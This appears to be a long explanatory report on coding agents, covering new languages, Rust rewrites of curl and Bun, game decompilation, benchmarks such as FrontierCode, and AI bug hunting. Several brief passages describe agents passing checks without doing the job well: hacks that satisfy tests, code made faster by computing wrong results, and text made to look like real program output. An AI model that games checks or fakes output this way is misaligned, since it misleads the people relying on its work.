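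Further pre-training has a drawback. Developers of models usually make a base version, which only continues text, and then train it to follow instructions. More training on raw code can damage the second skill, so the researchers trained the base version, which never had it. They then restored it by arithmetic on the parameters:

new model = base model trained on Gleam + (instruction model − base model)

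The part in brackets is the difference that instruction training made to each parameter. Adding it takes very little computation because it needs no further training. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 22% in Gleam and 20% in MoonBit this way, well ahead of a fine-tuned model from the same family with four times as many parameters. The method requires published versions of the model from before and after instruction training, so a company can't use it on GPT or Claude.

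### A syntax sheet for Cangjie

Providing context had more encouraging results with Cangjie, a programming language Huawei released in 2024 for apps on its HarmonyOS system. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) translated 248 Python exercises into Cangjie by hand. Of these, 164 require a single function and 84 require a class, which is a bundle of related functions. They tested six models in several ways. One prompt included a 2,146-token syntax sheet covering topics such as loops, lists and reserved words. The coding agents could read the official documentation and run the compiler.

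| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder | Tokens per task, Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 4.8% | 2.8% | about 1,000 |
| Syntax sheet | 50.4% | 33.9% | about 3,300 |
| Retrieved code | 33.9% | 16.5% | 1,700–4,600 |
| Retrieved documentation | 26.2% | 14.1% | 1,700–4,600 |
| Coding agent | 66.9% | 19.0–21.4% | 34,000–248,000 |

Without help, GPT-5 used Python's loop syntax or left out the parentheses Cangjie requires around conditions, and the compiler rejected nearly all of its programs. Across the six models, such borrowings from other languages caused 84% of failures without the sheet and 30% with it. Many of the remaining failures came from calls to library functions that Cangjie doesn't have, as one would expect, since the sheet covers grammar but little of the library.

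Retrieval did worse than the sheet, although it drew on far more text. For a task about string prefixes, the search returned a page about lists. The model then called `substring`, which doesn't exist in Cangjie. The search matched words, and an English request shares few words with the code it requires. In a small collection, the necessary example may also be missing.

These gains are much larger than those from the Gleam and MoonBit manual. Both studies used translations of HumanEval, a set of easy Python exercises. The Cangjie sheet raised GPT-5's score on HumanEval from 7% to 64% and DeepSeek-V3's from 2% to 41%. The studies used different languages, documents and models. Cheng and colleagues used only models with more than 200 billion parameters, since smaller ones scored close to zero in a trial run. Larger models may be better at applying a grammar they have just read. Even with the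 sheet, GPT-5 solved only 24% of the class exercises.

Having a Python solution to translate lowered GPT-5's score with a single prompt but raised it when the model ran as an agent. With a single prompt, adding a correct Python program to the sheet cut its score on the function exercises from 64% to 45%, because it carried over Python's grammar and fewer of its programs compiled. With the same kind of help, the agent's score on the class exercises rose from 32% to 58%. The agent could try its translation, read the compiler's errors and remove the Python that didn't work.

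Agents needed far more tokens to achieve this. GPT-5's agent used about 390,000 tokens per function exercise, more than 80 times as many as one prompt with the sheet. Cheng and colleagues found that ten separate attempts with the sheet included a correct program for 96% of the function exercises, while one run of the agent solved 85% and used eight times as many tokens. They acknowledge that the comparison favours the ten attempts, because the tests picked out the correct one, while the agent had to decide for itself when it was finished. Making several attempts is still useful for someone who already has a good test suite to check them.

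Feedback from running a program also helps some agents much more than others. In their study of esoteric languages, Sharma and colleagues varied how many times agents could run their code on each problem, from three to unlimited. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more problems as the limit rose, but Claude Haiku 4.5 solved few at any limit. The library of ready-made generator code also helped some models more than others. With it, GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 5 of 80 Brainfuck problems to 53, while Haiku went from 4 to 7.

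### Instruction files for coding agents

Many programmers now keep instructions for agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. The file might describe the project's folders, name the command that runs the tests and list style rules. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, and the companies that make agents recommend them.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones. The agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two smaller models. Compared with having no file, model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the lesser-known ones, while files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant,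 but the model-written files increased the cost by 20% or more.

The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for installing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the cost. The project descriptions didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner, presumably because an agent can list the folders and search them itself.

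In July 2026, a smaller experiment with newer models had much the same result. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on up to 17 tasks from three Python projects, three times under each condition. Sonnet's success rate was 53% without the file and 56% with it, and GPT-5.5's was 59% without it and 57% with it. Khatri calculated that an experiment this small had only a 57% chance of detecting an improvement of 30 percentage points, so it would often miss a large effect.

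Khatri's account of the near misses is more useful than the averages. In one task, the program had to renew its login before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a failure and tried again. In another, the agent built an entire optimisation step for a compiler and made a mistake in it. No description of the project would have prevented either error. However, a one-line warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes seemed to change how Sonnet worked. With the warning, Sonnet ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished in 34 minutes instead of 45. The comparison covered only five tasks, so the difference could be chance.

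The Cangjie sheet worked because it contained a grammar that the models had not learned. An AGENTS.md file for a Python project mostly repeats what the model learned in training or can find elsewhere in the repository. Both studies of these files used only Python. A project in Gleam, or one with a private library, might benefit more.

### curl in Rust

A reference program is most useful when it is large, because nobody has to write down what it does. curl is a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, and a huge number of other programs use it. It is written in C, where a mistake in handling memory can open a program to attack. The language Rust prevents most such mistakes, and people have asked for years, often as a joke, when curl would move to it.

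By November 2026, agents had rewritten curl in Rust at least twice. Daniel Stenberg, who has led curl for nearly 30 years, described the rewrites in his blog post *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026). He reports that the newer one turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks, and that its makers put the cost at 8,600 dollars.

Stenberg explained that this was possible because models had trained on curl's code for years, its documentation is extremely thorough, and hundreds of open-source programs show how to use it. The agents could also check the result against thousands of test cases. They only had to convert the C code and keep polishing it until the tests passed, and Stenberg thinks writing code once was never the hard part of software.

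His objection was that a copy matches its original only at one moment. While the agents were working, the curl project merged over 300 changes, including about 200 bug fixes, and he expected another 200 within a month. The copies had none of these changes. He conceded that their makers could convert each new change as it arrives, at about 11 a day. Agents that translated the whole program in three weeks seem easily able to do that, so the objection is mainly about whether anybody will keep paying for the work and answer users' reports.

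He also doubted the benefit. Of the 81 vulnerabilities the project had confirmed in curl so far in 2026, a language like Rust would probably have prevented 14. The other 67 were mistakes in logic, which a translation that reproduces curl's behaviour is likely to repeat. Tests don't help here, since curl's own tests had passed despite those mistakes.

The developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, used Claude to translate its code into Rust from Zig, a much less common language than C. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, estimated that a small team would need a year to convert the 500,000 lines of Zig, as quoted in HaraldvonBlauzahn's forum post *The Rustification of Bun*. About 50 parallel Claude processes produced over a million lines of Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000. Sumner can avoid Stenberg's objection by continuing development in the Rust version.

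### Rebuilding video games from the finished product

curl is weak evidence on the Stack Overflow heuristic, because it was both famous and easy to test. Video games separate the two better. Companies usually sell a game as machine code and keep its source code private, so a model is unlikely to have read the source in training.

Hobbyists decompile old games, meaning they reconstruct the source code, to run them on new computers, change them or look for glitches. In the strictest form, matching decompilation, they write a function in a language such as C, compile it with the compiler that the studio used and compare the output with the original game. If every byte is the same, the function is right. Few programming tasks have such an exact test, and an agent can run it thousands of times without asking a person.

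This work used to take several volunteers years for a game of moderate size. On 15 October 2026 decomp.dev, a website where they shared tools and tracked progress, announced that it was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported why the site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, was closing it. Encounter said that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra were much better at following complex directions and writing natural code, and that they sped up the work considerably when people guided them and reviewed the results. But Encounter said that people with an AI subscription were also taking unfinished projects, having a model complete them and releasing versions that barely functioned.

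A week earlier, Maurice Heumann had published *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026), an account of a more careful attempt. He writes that he and several others spent three months and more than 500 billion tokens trying to make an accurate, stable and complete recreation of a popular first-person shooter. A Tom's Hardware report, *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, identified the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009) and reported that 83% of functions matched the original byte for byte.

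The remaining functions may still behave correctly, because different instructions can have the same effect, but someone has to check that another way. Matching bytes also doesn't measure how readable the code is. The compiler discards comments and most names, so an agent could pass the check with a function called `f_2291` that nobody understands.

OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a benchmark of compiled programs, are consistent with this. Popular AI (2026), in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries*, reported that GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the challenges on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark uses private programs, so public answers can't account for much of that score.

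### Old business programs

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, published the same month, lists bank mainframe programs and games like *GoldenEye* and *Halo* among the old software that people are reverse-engineering with AI. Many of these mainframes run COBOL programs, written in a language from 1959 that banks and governments still use for payments and records. Companies want to move these programs to newer languages because few programmers know COBOL.

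Unlike curl, a bank's old COBOL program is private, its authors may have retired, and it often has few automatic tests. But it still runs, so the bank can feed last year's transactions to both the old program and the translated version and compare the results to the cent. An agent can use each difference to find and fix errors in the translation.

Past transactions cover only what has happened, so they may never test a rule for a leap year or a negative interest rate. The comparison also treats every quirk of the old program as correct. The old program might misread birth years before 1969, as `parse_date` does, while a second program corrects them by subtracting a century. If a translation then read 1965 correctly, the second program would change it to 1865. It is therefore safer to copy the behaviour first, including its faults, and repair it later, taking both programs into account.

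### Specified and checkable

A model that has learned many accepted Stack Overflow answers has seen precise descriptions of problems, along with code that at least one person has checked by trying it. The old program and its output provide the same kind of description and check for a game or a bank. This suggests that a model helps with a task to the extent that someone has specified the right result and something can check it, which is a better rule than the Stack Overflow heuristic.

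The rule explains several cases that the heuristic gets wrong. Agents did well with *Modern Warfare 2*, whose source code was private, and with Brainfuck, which has very few public programs, because they could run their attempts and compare the results. The rule also explains why Stenberg's thousands of tests mattered even though the models had already read curl's code.

But a specification and a way to check the work are not enough for a weak model. Qwen 2.5 Coder failed at Gleam with a complete manual, and being able to run its Brainfuck programs without limit was not enough for Haiku 4.5. Which models count as weak is also changing quickly, as the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on compiled programs shows.

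Public examples also still reduce the tokens and tools a model needs. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 91% of the HumanEval exercises in Python on its first attempt, from a short prompt and with no tools. The much stronger GPT-5 needed a compiler, the official documentation and nearly 400,000 tokens per exercise to solve 85% of the same exercises in Cangjie.

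## Writing code that has no close precedent

Programs can be new in different ways, and the Stack Overflow heuristic predicts different problems for each. Some combine familiar parts in an unusual way, such as a spot-the-difference game played with computer-generated trees. Training data includes many spot-the-difference games and plenty of code that draws trees, so a model only has to combine the two. Others do a familiar job with an unusual design. Public examples may do harm here, because the model has learned from thousands of them to do the job another way. A few need an algorithm nobody has published, so a model can recall only methods for related problems.

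### nanochat

nanochat does a familiar job with an unusual design. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI employee who later led AI work at Tesla, released it on 13 October 2025. Its 8,000 or so lines, mostly Python, train a small chatbot from scratch in about four hours on rented hardware, for about $100. Karpathy kept it compact and used few libraries. He reported that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex had been "net unhelpful" on the project, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why in an interview that Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, excerpted.

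Karpathy's example was the code that combines gradients in nanochat, which trains on eight graphics processors at once, each working through different text. Each processor calculates a gradient, a list of how much every parameter should change, and the processors have to combine their lists before the parameters are updated. Programs built on PyTorch usually leave this to a ready-made component called Distributed Data Parallel, but Karpathy had written his own routine and put it inside the optimiser, the part of the program that changes the parameters. The language models kept steering him towards the standard component.

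They also added error handling Karpathy didn't want and called outdated functions. He thought they remembered too much of how people on the internet usually do things. This is the same kind of mistake as writing `groupby` in a Polars program. But a manual page would not have fixed it, because Karpathy's own routine was already in the files.

Models did help him with two parts of nanochat: a routine report and the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces for the model. He was rewriting the tokenizer in Rust, a language fairly new to him. He felt safe letting a model write some of it because he had a Python version that he fully understood and tests to check the new one against.

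Karpathy changed his mind within three months. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he did about 80% of his coding by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% to agents in December. He still saw models keep building on wrong assumptions and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then shorten the code as soon as he asked. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison quoted.

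In March he set an agent to work on training code again. His system, autoresearch, gave it 630 lines of Python, one number to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, these together cut the time nanochat needs to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. One improvement added regularisation, a standard way to restrain parameters during training, to a group of parameters that had lacked it, an omission skilled people had missed during months of tuning the code.

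Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for better model designs. He replied that the older searches were useless by comparison, because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments.

Karpathy wanted a lower number in March, whereas in October he had wanted code that respected his design, so the better result came from a different test. An agent can lower a number without understanding why the code is arranged as it is, because changes that don't lower it are discarded. Autoresearch therefore shows that agents can improve unusual code when they can measure the result. The evidence that they also became better at working within somebody's unusual design comes from Karpathy's more general report about December.

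Tobias Lütke, who runs the shopping-software company Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, a program he wrote in 2005 to fill web pages with data. Willison reports that about 120 experiments led to 93 changes that made Liquid 53% faster on its benchmark. One change stored the numbers from 0 to 999 as text in advance, so the program no longer had to convert them each time. The trick is old, but none of Liquid's hundreds of contributors had applied it there in 20 years. Liquid had 974 automatic tests, so the agent could immediately check a faster version for errors.

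### Pinball, lava lamps and trees

In August 2025 the programming author Al Sweigart spent a week asking ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for small, complete programs. He acted as if he couldn't program, so he could only describe what was wrong and ask again. *Vibe Coding Experiment Failures* (Sweigart, 2025) lists the programs he could not get the models to produce.

| Request | What the models produced |
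|---|---|
| Pinball | Versions of Pong, with a ball moving at constant speed |
| A lava lamp whose blobs merge and separate, without circles | Shapes that vibrated and never separated, sometimes perfect circles |
| A circular maze | Scattered walls, unreachable areas and broken controls |
| A Chinese abacus | Beads that slid wrongly and a false total, sometimes negative |
| A quiz on a map of Africa | A continent shaped like a potato, usually without Madagascar |
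| A family tree editor | One box, with no way to add a second |

Sweigart concluded that models fail at anything "slightly unusual" and fall back on the nearest common program. The lava lamp fits this explanation well, since his request had ruled out circles. Pinball fits less well, because people have been writing pinball games for decades. Nearly everything on the list has to look right on a screen, and Sweigart noted separately that the models were bad at coordinates and drawing. A model that writes a program in a chat and never sees the program's window would have trouble drawing an abacus, even if its training data described many of them. Sweigart also published only the failures, so the list doesn't show how often the models fail.

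Fourteen months later, in *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) described four games he had vibe coded, writing prompts and never looking at the code. He enjoyed playing all of them. For *Tree Appreciator*, he asked Claude Opus 5.5 for a game about appreciating the differences between two generated trees, and told it to think hard about making the game fun and beautiful. Its first response was a finished spot-the-difference game with three-dimensional trees.

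Willison recounts that another game, in the style of *Command & Conquer*, was boring until he told Opus 5.5 to make it a lot more fun, and that the model then spent 12 hours playtesting new features and adjusting the balance. In August 2026 he had asked Claude Fable 5 for a game about a raccoon heist, and the result looked like a game but played poorly. In September he was still telling audiences that making games fun was a job for people.

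The models had improved greatly between the two accounts, but the requests also differed. Sweigart asked for particular behaviour and could tell when a bead moved the wrong way. Willison left most of the design to the model, so many different games would have pleased him. He also recommended three.js, a library for 3D graphics in a web browser, while Sweigart mostly insisted on tkinter, Python's built-in tool for windows and buttons. Willison's games belong to familiar genres, and he thinks that building a game that plays well has become easy and the hard part is now thinking of a new concept.

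The visual improvement is hard to dispute, since a model that draws Africa as a potato shape could not have drawn those trees. Willison's games are weaker evidence about requests for one exact, odd behaviour. He included such requests in a broader claim in November 2026, when he wrote that Claude Fable 5.2 could build any software he could imagine and describe clearly. That claim rests on one very skilled user's experience over a few weeks.

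### Faster than the existing code

Max Woolf, a data scientist, wrote in May 2025 that he seldom used language models and had doubts about coding agents. By February 2026 he had changed his mind and written a long account of why, which Willison recommended. For years Woolf had tested new models by asking for a Rust program that draws word clouds, but the results had always been too simple to work. Claude Opus 4.5 built one that also ran in a web browser.

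Woolf then had agents write standard machine-learning algorithms in Rust. Codex sped up each program, Opus sped it up further, and a last step brought the output back into line with that of a trusted version. Without that step, an agent could make a program faster by making it calculate the wrong thing. By Woolf's measurements, the new version of UMAP, an algorithm that turns data with many dimensions into a flat map, ran 9 to 30 times faster than the usual Python library and 2 to 10 times faster than an existing Rust one.

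Woolf used these results to answer the complaint that models only repeat what is on GitHub. He argued that code faster than anything that exists must take an original approach. His argument rules out copying a whole program, but UMAP itself is a published algorithm, and a program can become faster by combining many known tricks that nobody had put together before. Some of the speedup over Python also comes from using Rust, which is a much faster language.

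*Building low-level software with only coding agents* describes how agents built a whole program, an image compressor in Rust, in five days without the author typing any of the code. This took 520 agent conversations and about $2,900. The agents wrote every algorithm instead of relying on libraries, and the result performed nearly as well as a compressor that people had been optimising for 30 years. Image compression is well documented, though, so the agents had good descriptions to follow.

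### Practice on checkable problems

Many programmers give the same date for the change. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, quotes Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last line of code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades of programming. Fowler also notes that the Christmas break gave busy people time to try the new models, so some may have noticed in December an improvement that had come earlier. But Karpathy had tried the agents in October and found them unhelpful, so free time can't explain his change of mind.

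The most likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose solutions can be checked automatically. Karpathy called it the major new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model trained to predict text learns to write Distributed Data Parallel because people usually write it. When a model practises on a project with its own way of synchronising gradients, it is rewarded only if the program passes its tests, so unfamiliar code that works is rewarded as much as familiar code.

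Suppose a model makes eight attempts to write a function that reads the invoice date "26W10-3", and two pass the tests. Training makes the steps in those two attempts slightly more probable and the steps in the other six less probable. If the successful attempts began by reading the company's manual and ended by testing the date 1 January, training strengthens those habits too, and a coding agent can use them in a project unlike anything on the internet.

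In November 2025 Karpathy gave three conditions for this kind of practice. A model must be able to restart from the same point, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic score for each. Programming meets all three unusually well, because a copy of a project takes seconds to restore and many projects already have tests.

AI companies publish little about how they train their best models, so the evidence that reinforcement learning caused the jump is mostly circumstantial. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, gave more of this training to Kimi K3, a model that had already had a lot of it. The model's score rose from 68.5% to 73.0% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE 1.1 and from 21.5% to 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard tasks that agents do by typing commands. The starting model was the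 same, so the extra training must account for the gain. But GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4, so most of the gap between Kimi K3 and the best models has other causes or comes from far more training of the same kind.

This kind of training can only reward what the check measures. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarises a spring 2026 talk in which Karpathy complained that Claude Opus 4.7 could reorganise a 100,000-line program, yet told him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. He attributed such gaps to what companies choose to train on.

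Code has similar gaps, because testing a program's output does not measure whether the next programmer will understand the code. For example, an agent adding a customer import might write a second date parser because it didn't find the existing `parse_date`, and all the tests would still pass. If both parsers turn 1965 into 2065, a programmer who later fixes one may not know to fix the other.

*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a report from early 2026, describes this weakness in a real project. The programmer complained that the agent kept writing hacks where a principled solution existed. In a parser, for example, it used text patterns to classify words as variables, theorems or definitions. After identifying the patterns as inadequate, the agent added more rules of thumb instead of changing the approach.

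### Would a maintainer merge it?

For about two years, the usual measure of coding agents was SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real problems from public Python projects so that hidden tests pass. In November 2025 programmers noticed a jump in what agents could do, but it barely showed in the scores. Willison recorded 77.9% for OpenAI's new GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 76.2% for Google's new Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already a couple of months old.

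According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Exposure during training also makes LeetCode results hard to interpret, since a model may have memorized a published answer.

FrontierCode, which Cognition introduced in June 2026, tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Introducing FrontierCode* that models had shown they could write correct code, and that the open question was whether they could write good code. In October, Cognition released a harder version, described in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). More than 20 open-source developers wrote its problems and marking criteria for projects they maintain, each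 spending over 40 hours per task. A solution scores zero if it fails any of the criteria marked as blocking.

Cognition added more criteria for thoroughness, meaning requirements that an agent should infer. If a request mentions a bug in one place and a related place has the same bug, the agent should fix both. In the example above, it would have to find the second date parser. Other criteria cover conventions and design, such as reusing what the project already has.

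| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

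The two leading models lost about 10 points on the harder version and the others lost 19 to 27, so the gap between models grows when tasks are larger and less fully specified. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The 49.1% score is a weighted total of all the criteria, not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. A change can lose points and still meet all the blocking criteria, so the share that met them should be at least as high as the score. There is also no human score to compare with. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because an audit had found an overlooked edge case. Some changes that people wrote and maintainers accepted might therefore fail the benchmark.

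Cognition contrasts its tasks with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0 that specifies almost everything. The agent has to replace the part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, that decides whether two networks have the same structure. The request lists the awkward cases and the features to leave out, and requires the new program to be at least 5,000 times faster than the original. Cognition says that models have become very good at following careful specifications like this. Yet the best model in its September table failed about 42% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a program can still be hard to write when its specification is complete.

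### Beating published algorithms

In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do computer science research. They took the code released with a paper, deleted the part that contained the paper's contribution, and asked an agent to write something better. They built 47 tasks this way, in fields from databases to robotics, and added one original problem in code-breaking.

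An agent had five hours to work. It had no internet access, so it could not download the missing code. It could submit a version at any time and learn its score on one set of tests. It then chose a final version, which the researchers tested on cases the agent had not seen. To pass, this version had to meet a threshold on every measure in every case. The researchers based the thresholds on the original code's performance.

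Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the tasks and that the other 11 agents each passed fewer than half. There were 16 tasks that no agent passed. By December the leaderboard had 20 models, and Opus 5.5 still led with 28 passes, ahead of two Gemini 4 models with 26 each.

An agent does not always need a new algorithm to pass. The papers are public, so a model may have read the deleted method in training and needed only to rebuild and tune it. In one video-generation task, the agent's solution had to be just 4% faster than the original, with similar picture quality. Faisal wrote that the agents rebuild known contributions instead of inventing new ones, but one solution seems to be a real invention.

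That task was about private information retrieval, which lets someone read one entry of a database without revealing to the server which one. In the published method, QuarterPIR, the server's reply includes a value for every group of entries. The client (the program making the request) needs only one of these values, to correct its own records after the previous lookup, but requesting only that value would reveal the location of the previous lookup. Muse Wonder 1.0 had the server send two checksums instead of all the values. The client can already identify the two groups that may differ from its records, so it can work out both differences from the two checksums.

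An example with ordinary numbers shows why. Suppose the client knows that only its values for groups 3 and 7 can be wrong, by unknown amounts *a* and *b*. The first checksum, the sum of all the values, is 5 higher than the client expected. The second, which multiplies each value by its group number before adding, is 23 higher.

*a* + *b* = 5

3*a* + 7*b* = 23

The only solution is *a* = 3 and *b* = 2. The server has sent two numbers instead of one for every group, and it has received no information about which groups the client needed. Faisal reports a saving of 27% of the data in each lookup.

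The checksums come from RAID-6, a way of arranging disks so that a computer can recover the data if any two of them fail. The new algorithm is an unusual combination of known parts, as many human inventions are. A model that knows both fields well may be well placed to find such combinations. Mang and colleagues noticed this one only by reading the agents' code, because the benchmark counts a pass the same whether it saves a few bytes or hundreds. The count of 28 passes therefore doesn't show how many contain an idea this good.

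Another task involved a circuit that decides which packet of data a network device sends next. Claude Opus 5.5 moved all of the circuit's counters out of memory and into registers, which are faster but take up more of the chip. Its circuit was faster than the original at every size tested and received the highest score. But it was also the largest of the three that passed, and it can't handle queues as big as those the original was designed for. Neither drawback affected the score. Gemini 4 Argon started an important check earlier, which gave a smaller speed-up but kept the circuit roughly its original size. An engineer might well prefer that circuit.

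### Is coding solved?

In a November 2026 episode of *Lenny's Podcast* called "Coding is solved—now what do we do?", Willison (2026) made a narrower claim than the title. He said that the skill fading away was typing out the code, and that engineers still had to decide what was worth building, weigh the trade-offs and make sure the result was fast and secure. He had trouble imagining someone without technical knowledge producing software good enough for other people to use.

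Cognition wrote a month earlier that software engineering by agents was far from solved. In its experience with Devin, models struggled to infer what users wanted, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change, so people had to step in. Cognition was promoting a harder benchmark, but it also sells Devin, so it has little reason to exaggerate the agent's faults.

These positions disagree less than they seem to. If coding means turning a clear description into a working program, the best models of late 2026 can do it for most everyday software, including software that nobody has written before. They sometimes do it for problems where success means matching a researcher's best work. If coding includes choosing a design that will still make sense in three years, the evidence that models can do it is much weaker, partly because nobody has had time to collect it. The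 first agents that Karpathy and Willison trusted with most of their code are only a year old. FrontierCode evaluates one change at a time, so it doesn't measure the trouble that a second date parser causes several changes later.

In three weeks of November 2026, Willison used Fable 5.2 to publish three new versions of Datasette and five of LLM, two programs he has maintained for years. He thought the model's taste almost exactly matched his own, though he knows both programs thoroughly and would notice a bad design quickly. He had never read the code of his games, which matters little as long as nobody depends on them.

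Better models may also make poor design easier to repair. If a program has thorough tests, its owner can have an agent simplify or replace it whenever it becomes too tangled to change. That would not have helped with the packet circuit, because no test measured its size.

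## Searching existing and legacy code for bugs

A search for bugs can be worthwhile even if it misses most of them, whereas a new program has to work in every part. If an agent finds one serious fault in a bank's payment program and overlooks ten, the bank is still better off than before. The agent can also read the program it is searching, so it matters less whether anyone has published a similar one.

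### From a file to a report

A search starts with a person or a script choosing related files for the model to read, because large programs don't fit into a model's context and models tend to do worse as the context grows. Code that handles input from outside the program is a common first choice, because attackers can reach mistakes there most easily.

The model reads the files and proposes a fault. For example, if the `parse_date` function in a bank's old Python customer program reads the birth year 65 as 2065 instead of 1965, a model would probably point this out, because Python's rule for two-digit years is well documented.

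Someone then has to check whether real input reaches the fault. The mistake in `parse_date` never shows if the rest of the program only passes it invoice dates from this century, but it matters if the customer form passes it birthdays. Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) describes a genuine security fault that a researcher reported in September 2025, in curl's code for Kerberos logins to file servers. Another bug had stopped that code from working at all, so no attacker could reach the fault. The project removed the feature.

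The next step is to reproduce the fault by running the program. Here a single call to `parse_date` is enough. The run has to be real, because a model can also write text that looks like a program's output.

Several agents may describe the same bug in different ways. One might report a customer with a negative age, while another reports a pension that starts in 2130. A single change to the `parse_date` function would fix both, so they count as one bug. The program's owner then gets a report, ideally a short explanation with the reproduction attached.

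Microsoft has automated most of this in a system called MDASH, which runs more than 100 specialised agents on several different models. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes the later stages. One group of agents debates whether input can reach each proposed fault and whether an attacker could use it. Another stage merges findings that the same patch would fix. The last stage builds and runs an input that should trigger the fault, where the kind of bug allows this. For C programs it can use AddressSanitizer, which detects when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. Tools like this don't detect incorrect data, such as a customer's birth year recorded as 2065, so someone still has to know what the right answer is.

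### Unfamiliar programs with familiar faults

A model often invents function names when it writes calls to a private library. This is less of a problem when it searches the library for bugs, because the names are in its context. It still needs to have learned in training what mistakes programmers make, but the same mistakes recur in otherwise unrelated programs.

Python extensions written in C are a good example, since one for editing photos and one for analysing networks can both have the same bug. Python counts how many places in a program are using each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. In C code, programmers have to update this count by hand. If they forget to add one, Python may free an object that is still in use, and if they forget to subtract one, the memory is never freed.

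Daniel Diniz, a hobbyist, built a tool on Claude Code with 13 agents, each of which looks for a different kind of fault in Python C extensions. Edge (2026), in *Using LLMs to find Python C-extension bugs*, reported that Diniz ran it on 44 extensions with nearly a million lines of code and counted more than 575 confirmed bugs. The extensions all have to follow the same rules as Python itself for counting references to objects.

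The Stack Overflow heuristic may still apply to the kinds of bug AI tools find. In May 2026, Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that AI tools found new instances of established kinds of error, and that he had not seen one report a new kind of vulnerability. People have described the established kinds in public for decades.

Models also use public knowledge of how a program should behave. In the telnet protocol, for example, the byte 255 marks the start of a command, so a program has to send 255 twice to transmit it as ordinary data. One of the tools found a place where curl didn't do this. To find the same mistake in code for a company's private protocol, a model would need the company's description of the protocol.

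Finding another of curl's bugs required no outside knowledge. A comment said that one argument of a function was optional, but the function would crash without it. Stenberg was impressed that the tool compared the comment with the code, though he warned that outdated comments can mislead it into reporting faults that don't exist. That seems a particular risk with legacy code, where a comment may describe what the function did twenty years ago.

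Programmers already had two ways to search code for bugs automatically. Static analysers read a program without running it and check it against fixed rules, such as never using memory after releasing it. Fuzzers run a program on many altered inputs and record which ones make it crash, which saves programmers the work of reproducing the crash. But a fuzzer that checks only for crashes misses bugs that produce a wrong result without crashing the program, such as an incorrect birth year.

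The curl project had used both for years and dealt with every warning, so Stenberg was surprised when a new tool produced over 200 suspected faults. He thought one main reason was that static analysers need a working build of the program. curl has too many possible build combinations for anyone to build them all, and some are specific to one operating system or processor. A model can process the code as text without building it, so it examined parts that hardly any other tool had checked.

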